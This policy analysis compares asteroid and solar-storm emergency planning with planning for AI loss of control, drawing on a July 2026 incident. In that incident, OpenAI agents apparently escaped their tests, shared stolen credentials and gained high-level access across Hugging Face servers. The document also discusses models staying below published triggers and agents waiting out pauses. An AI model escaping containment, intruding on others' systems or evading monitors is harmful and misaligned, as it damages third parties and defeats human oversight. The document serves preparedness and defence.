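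The White House published its first national space weather strategy in October 2015 and revised it in 2019. A 2016 executive order assigned roles to agencies, and Congress put many of these into law in 2020. FEMA's 2019 *Federal Operating Concept for Impending Space Weather Events* focuses on the period between a forecast and the storm's arrival, and explains how federal agencies would share the warning and prepare.

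Forecasters can see a solar eruption leave the Sun, usually between 15 hours and a few days before it reaches Earth. But they cannot tell how badly it will affect Earth until it passes satellites about 1.5 million kilometers away, often less than an hour before it arrives.

Congress also decided who could give orders to power companies before any solar storm had caused a national blackout. Under a law from December 2015, the president can declare a grid security emergency if a severe solar storm is about to hit. The energy secretary can then order power companies to take emergency measures. The orders lapse after 15 days unless the government renews them. No federal law gives officials a similar power over data centers during an AI loss of control.

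Britain added severe space weather to its internal risk assessment in 2011 and to its public register in 2012, although no solar storm had ever caused a national emergency there. This shows that the register can include a disaster the country has never suffered. Severe space weather is now risk 49 in the register, and the UK government includes it among the country's most significant risks, in a group of threats to the satellites that many services depend on.

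The strongest solar storm in two decades reached Earth on May 10, 2024. US forecasters had issued a severe storm watch the day before, their first since 2005. By coincidence, federal agencies had just finished a two-day exercise on space weather. Grid operators took precautions and there were no major blackouts, though GPS errors stopped some American farmers from planting. The warnings worked, but the storm was only about half as strong as common estimates of the 1859 storm, and it did not test how the government would manage a blackout lasting weeks.

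### How long official planning took

Both risks took decades to get from a scientific warning to an emergency procedure.

| Stage | Asteroids | Solar storms |
|---|---|---|
| Early warnings | A 1980 study blames an asteroid for killing the dinosaurs; a large asteroid narrowly misses Earth in 1989 | The 1859 storm; the Quebec blackout in 1989 |
| Official attention | NASA starts a search program in 1998 | A National Academies report in 2008 warns of damage of up to $2 trillion in a year; Britain assesses the risk in 2011 |
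| A later scare | Chelyabinsk, 2013 | A very powerful eruption misses Earth in 2012 |
| First US national strategy | 2018 | 2015 |
| US emergency procedures | 2021 | 2019 |

A national asteroid strategy came 38 years after the dinosaur study, and one for space weather came 26 years after the Quebec blackout. Scientific studies provided the argument for planning, but visible events seem to have sped it up. According to the National Science and Technology Council, a comet's collision with Jupiter in 1994 encouraged Congress to back a search for large asteroids. The UN endorsed the creation of the warning network and the advisory group the year after the Chelyabinsk meteor.

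Even after the Chelyabinsk meteor, the US took more than five years to produce its asteroid strategy. If planning for AI loss of control followed the same timetable after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a national strategy would appear in late 2031.

Officials began preparing before the strategy was written, however. In 2010 the White House science office wrote a memorandum on what agencies should do if astronomers found a dangerous object, including whom NASA should notify. The exercises also began five years before the strategy. Officials could likewise write a short interim procedure for AI well before a full plan.

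Governments can also miss targets set in law. In 2005 Congress gave NASA 15 years to find 90 percent of the potentially hazardous objects at least 140 meters wide. By 2023, three years after the deadline, astronomers had found only about 42 percent of the near-Earth objects of that size.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Scientists use craters, sky surveys and recorded explosions to estimate how often asteroids hit Earth. The *Reference Sheet* for the 2024 exercise gives an average of one impact a year for objects 5 meters wide. No one can make a similar estimate for AI loss of control, because it has never happened.

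The US and British governments have prepared for severe solar storms without knowing precisely how often they occur. In 2012 the physicist Pete Riley put the chance of another storm like the Carrington event at about 12 percent per decade. In 2019 David Moriña and colleagues put it below 2 percent. A skeptic can fairly reply that such a storm has happened at least once, while the chance of losing control of AI might be zero. Solar storm planning therefore shows that governments can prepare when estimates disagree, but it does not show that loss of control is a real danger.

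A larger difference between asteroids and AI is that asteroids follow known physics. Further observations of an asteroid should eventually move the estimated chance of impact to zero or 100 percent. NASA can also simulate millions of possible impacts to estimate the damage. Further tests of an AI model don't provide the same certainty, because the model may behave differently outside the test.

Astronomers can also publish their thresholds without affecting what an asteroid does, whereas a capable model might have learned a published AI plan from its training data and could try to stay below the triggers. Governments could reduce this problem by publishing who is in charge and what powers they have, while keeping some detection methods private.

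Evidence about an escaped AI agent is also harder to share. Observatories in many countries could track the asteroid 2024 YR4 and check one another's results, but when an AI agent escapes, most of the records belong to its developer. An AI warning network would need a right to see those records. Otherwise, it would mostly pass on what the company told it.

Probability thresholds would not work for AI. The 1 percent rule for asteroids is useful because specialists with the same observations get nearly the same answer. Experts asked about an escaped model might give answers from almost zero to near certainty, and officials could choose the one they preferred.

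A plan for AI would do better to use events that someone can confirm, such as an agent running on another organization's computers or a model's weights leaving the company. It could still keep the best feature of the asteroid rule, the requirement to issue a notice whenever an event meets the threshold, even if the news is embarrassing.

Planners for AI loss of control could not count on a long warning either. The imaginary asteroid was 14 years away and 2024 YR4 was almost eight, though asteroids can also arrive without notice, as the one at Chelyabinsk did. Solar storms are a better model for AI because officials have a few days' warning at most, and sometimes less than a day, so they have to decide beforehand who will do what.

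### What AI planners could copy

A government can name a lead agency without knowing how often a threat occurs or the physics behind it. In January 2025, it was already clear who should announce the threat from asteroid 2024 YR4 and who should advise on space missions. But after the intrusion at Hugging Face, the government never publicly said who was in charge.

The notification procedure would also transfer well to AI incidents. A government could keep a contact list of AI developers, data centers and foreign officials, check it every year and write the first notice in advance. It would also need rules for giving the all-clear. These would be harder to write than the rules for an asteroid, because the absence of suspicious network activity does not prove that every copy of a model is gone.

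Regular exercises are useful for AI as well, especially if officials follow up on what each one finds. RAND's exercise on uncontrolled AI agents revealed many problems, but no agency has to report whether anyone has fixed them. NASA and FEMA also change the scenario each time. Their 2022 exercise, for example, gave participants six months' warning of an asteroid impact. Varying AI scenarios too would make officials less likely to prepare for only one kind of escape.

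Asteroid planners also leave some of the work to general emergency systems. The 2023 strategy asks that future editions of the general federal response plans cover asteroid impacts, and says a new public alert system just for asteroids is not warranted. Specialists concentrate on tracking and deflecting the object. An AI annex to a general emergency plan would divide the work in much the same way.

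AI planners should be more careful about copying the order of the asteroid work. Governments spent decades on finding asteroids before they gave much attention to preparing for an impact. That was reasonable, because they would probably have years to prepare after finding a dangerous asteroid. If an AI system were already copying itself between data centers, officials would have to start containing it with whatever powers and contacts they had that day.

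## How fast a government would have to act

Supporters of planning want governments to make decisions in advance because a loss of control could develop faster than officials can decide what to do. In a new kind of emergency, officials normally have to find out what is happening, agree on who leads, check their legal powers and consult the companies and countries involved, which can take days.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face partly supports this argument, because OpenAI's agents moved through Hugging Face's systems within hours. But most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI realized what its agents had done, and faster government decisions would not have shortened that part.

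### How delay adds up

A hypothetical example shows why hours might matter. Suppose one copy of a model is running on outside computers, and the number of copies doubles every D hours. A delay of T hours multiplies the number by 2^(T/D). If D is 6, the one copy becomes 16 after a day and 4,096 after three days.

| Delay | Copies if they double every 6 hours | Every day | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|
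| 1 day | 16 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 3 days | 4,096 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 9 days | 69 billion | 512 | 2.4 |
| 15 days | Over a billion billion | 32,768 | 4.4 |

Nobody knows how long the number of AI copies would take to double (D), and the case for acting quickly depends heavily on D. If copies doubled every week, a government that took three days to decide would face only about a third more of them, and it could reasonably spend that time checking the evidence.

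The July intrusion gives a rough idea of how quickly agents can take over computers. The agents went from one Hugging Face server to 41 in about two days. If the number grew at a constant percentage rate, it doubled about every nine hours. But the agents only sent commands to these servers. The models were still running at OpenAI, and copying them would have required much more powerful machines.

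### What would slow the growth

The largest numbers in the table are impossible, because a leading model needs specialized chips and the world has far too few of them for 69 billion copies. If the model could get at most 10,000 suitable servers, its growth would slow as it neared that limit. The logistic curve, a standard formula for growth toward a ceiling K, gives K / (1 + (K − 1) / 2^(T/D)) copies, starting from one. With K at 10,000 and D still at 6 hours, there would be 16 copies after one day, about 2,900 after three days and about 9,900 after five.

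In this example, a government would gain a great deal by acting on the first day instead of the third, although officials would know least at the start. Waiting from the fifth day to the ninth would do little further harm, because the model would already have nearly every server it could get.

Copying also takes time. A one-terabyte file of weights would take about 2.2 hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, and about 22 hours at a tenth of that speed. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, adds that an escaped system might have to gather computing power from scattered devices and overcome their defenses, while responders could use whole data centers.

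More copies would also be harder to hide. Suppose that in any six-hour period, the owner of each server has a 1 percent chance of noticing the copy on it. With 16 copies, the chance that at least one owner notices is about 15 percent. With 256 copies, which the model would have after about two days, it is about 92 percent. These figures assume that each owner's chance of noticing is independent, but in practice a trick that hid one copy would probably hide the others too.

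Finding one copy of the model would alert responders but wouldn't stop it from spreading. If copies doubled every six hours, responders would have to remove half of them in each six-hour period just to keep the total steady. Blocking the model's access to new servers would probably work better than removing existing copies, but cloud companies could do this only if someone told them what to look for.

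### How long it takes to notice and report

The intervals from July show how differently agents and organizations moved.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From a Hugging Face server first revealing its credentials to agents sharing them | 26 minutes |
| From the first command on a Hugging Face server to high-level access across several groups of servers | Under 13 hours |
| Reporting limit in a 2025 proposal | 24 hours |
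| New York's reporting limit | 72 hours |
| From the first command on a Hugging Face server to OpenAI's realization | 9 days |
| From the agents regaining internet access to OpenAI's realization | 12 days |
| California's usual reporting limit | 15 days |
| From the June 27 alert to OpenAI's realization | 23 days |

People could not have kept up with the agents by reading their messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). One person spending a minute on each would need about seven weeks of nonstop reading.

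The 24-hour limit is part of the proposal for "national security cases" in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025). Ortega modeled the proposal on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research. The proposal covers models that companies have released to the public, so it would have to be extended to internal research models to cover most of what happened in July. Ortega says developers could in principle write national security cases for internal use too.

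A company's time to report an incident starts only when it discovers the incident. If OpenAI discovered this one on July 20, the three deadlines would have fallen on July 21, July 23 and August 4, all after the break-in was over. If the June 27 alert counted as the discovery, they would have fallen on June 28, June 30 and July 12. The two shorter deadlines would have given officials at least 11 days' warning before the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face, while California's would have fallen the day after. The state laws did not cover this incident, so the comparison is only about the length of the deadlines. Still, the definition of discovery would have mattered more than whether the deadline was one day or three.

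OpenAI has since adopted a much shorter limit for its own staff. Its monitors, which read agents' reasoning and actions, are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff are on call around the clock for the most severe alerts, and are expected to pause the work if they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

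On June 27 the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need evidence to let it continue, so they would have to stop it if they were unsure. No government could review an alert that quickly, but it could require developers to have such a rule and check that they follow it.

### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets already use automatic measures for events that people cannot follow in real time. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US stock prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. A fund manager's computer program was selling E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 of them between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m.

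At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the CME exchange in Chicago paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades, according to the Institute for Financial Markets. The price had just reached its lowest point of the day. After the pause, selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared and the price began to recover, although the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51.

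No official could have made that decision in time, and the safeguard did not depend on anyone knowing the cause. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists preliminary findings from May 18 and fuller findings from September 30, nearly five months after the crash.

Another safeguard slowed trading in some stocks on the New York Stock Exchange, but other exchanges did not have the same mechanism. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators suspected this mismatch had aggravated the crash. In June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a rule requiring all US exchanges to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Cloud companies would need similar coordination, because a model cut off by one company might move to another.

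The first version of the rule caused false alarms because it reacted only after a trade, so a mistaken trade at an absurd price could halt trading in that stock. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that the replacement, approved in 2012, blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price. If the price does not return to the band within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

The SEC also revised the market-wide trading halts. A fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens near the end of the day, and a fall of 20 percent stops it until the next day. The new system for individual stocks began in April 2013, almost three years after the crash.

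Planners for AI emergencies could copy several parts of this design. The smallest halts are brief and affect one stock, larger halts require a larger fall in price, and regulators changed the triggers after seeing them fail. But an exchange can halt trading because every trade passes through a system that can refuse it. No similar checkpoint exists between an escaped AI system and all the computers it might reach. Automatic halts would therefore work best inside a developer or cloud company, before the AI system escapes.

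### What a government could order in time

A government can act quickly when a model runs only on its developer's computers and the developer cooperates. In June 2026, a single letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Shutting a model down can still take days. After the July 19 alert, OpenAI needed six days to stop all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

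OpenAI had full authority over its computers and still took ten days to find the last running version from that model's family. Its staff would still have had to search for it under a government order. The company is now developing tools to find and stop tests based on the type of agent or task involved. Officials could ask every large developer to demonstrate such a tool and could time the demonstration.

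Copies of the AI on other companies' computers would be harder to stop, because it is unclear who could order a data center to disconnect a customer. The players in RAND's "robot insurgency" exercise also thought the US government had little ability to shut down compromised robots, vehicles and infrastructure. Some suggested that manufacturers would have to build physical switches into the machines.

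Smith and colleagues report that the players worried about further attacks, and that this uncertainty would have pushed them toward more aggressive, even disruptive, measures. Officials without a plan might therefore overreact as well as act too slowly.

Vermeer examined drastic options that the United States could try alone and at short notice if a rogue AI were spreading around the world and threatening an imminent catastrophe.

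| Option | Would it work? | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics | Highly uncertain, since buildings shield much of the equipment inside them | Could wreck power grids and provoke nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the global internet | Might slow the AI's spread but would not remove it; the network has many owners and alternative routes | Would disrupt finance, public safety and essential services |
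| Releasing other AI tools against it | Relatively more promising, but speculative | The tools could themselves get out of control |

Vermeer roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong electromagnetic pulses would take about 150 nuclear explosions, which other nuclear powers could mistake for the start of a war. After an internet shutdown, responders would still have to find and remove the AI, and they would have to coordinate that work without the internet.

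The paper is preliminary and covers only the most extreme cases. It leaves out narrower measures, such as cutting power to a data center, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better if responders knew where the AI was running. The options are poor partly because Vermeer assumed there was no time to start lengthy talks with other countries. If governments had held those talks beforehand, they could combine local, national and regional measures that would do less harm. This is a good argument for preparing early, though Vermeer concludes that preventing such a crisis matters most because there may be no effective way to end one.

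Some researchers would prepare much more extensively. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a scenario in which countries jointly build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities. This could eventually lead to a worldwide halt. The switch would save time in an emergency because the monitoring and agreements would already exist, but it would require far more international cooperation than a response plan.

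### Events that are too fast or too slow for a plan

An AI system could spread too fast for any written plan to contain it. If the copies in the earlier example doubled every hour, they would occupy nearly all 10,000 servers in well under a day. A plan that began by calling a meeting of ministers would do little to contain them. An AI system might also do nothing noticeable until it had spread everywhere, so responders would never see the early growth. In both cases, only safeguards that were already running could stop the spread, although a plan might still help people cope with the damage.

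A slow loss of control may not need an emergency plan, but it can speed up suddenly. If copies of an AI system doubled every few months, or people gradually handed decisions to AI systems, regulators and legislators would have time to use ordinary procedures. OpenAI's agents, however, wrote their first stray file to the company's internal software server on April 20, 2026, 82 days before they first ran a command at Hugging Face, and then gained high-level access there in less than 13 hours.

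Ordinary investigation during those 82 days might have prevented the break-in, so emergency planning was not the only remedy. But nobody watching the slow phase could have known how long it would last.

### The risk of false alarms

Decisions made in advance can also go wrong, because an automatic trigger cannot distinguish a real emergency from a case that is only unusual. Suppose a company runs 100,000 tests a year and agents escape in ten of them. An alarm that caught all ten but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the other tests would produce about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 11 would be real.

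Whether these false alarms are acceptable depends on what the alarm does. If it paused one test for an hour each time, the company would lose about 100 hours of testing a year. If it shut down a data center each time, the company would soon turn the alarm off. A hacker could also set it off to shut down a hospital's computers. This supports letting the alarm trigger only small, easily reversed steps and leaving the rest to a named official.

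Restarting AI agents after a pause needs more caution than restarting trading on a stock market, which happens automatically after a short halt. An agent could wait for the pause to end. In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within about a day of their tests resuming.
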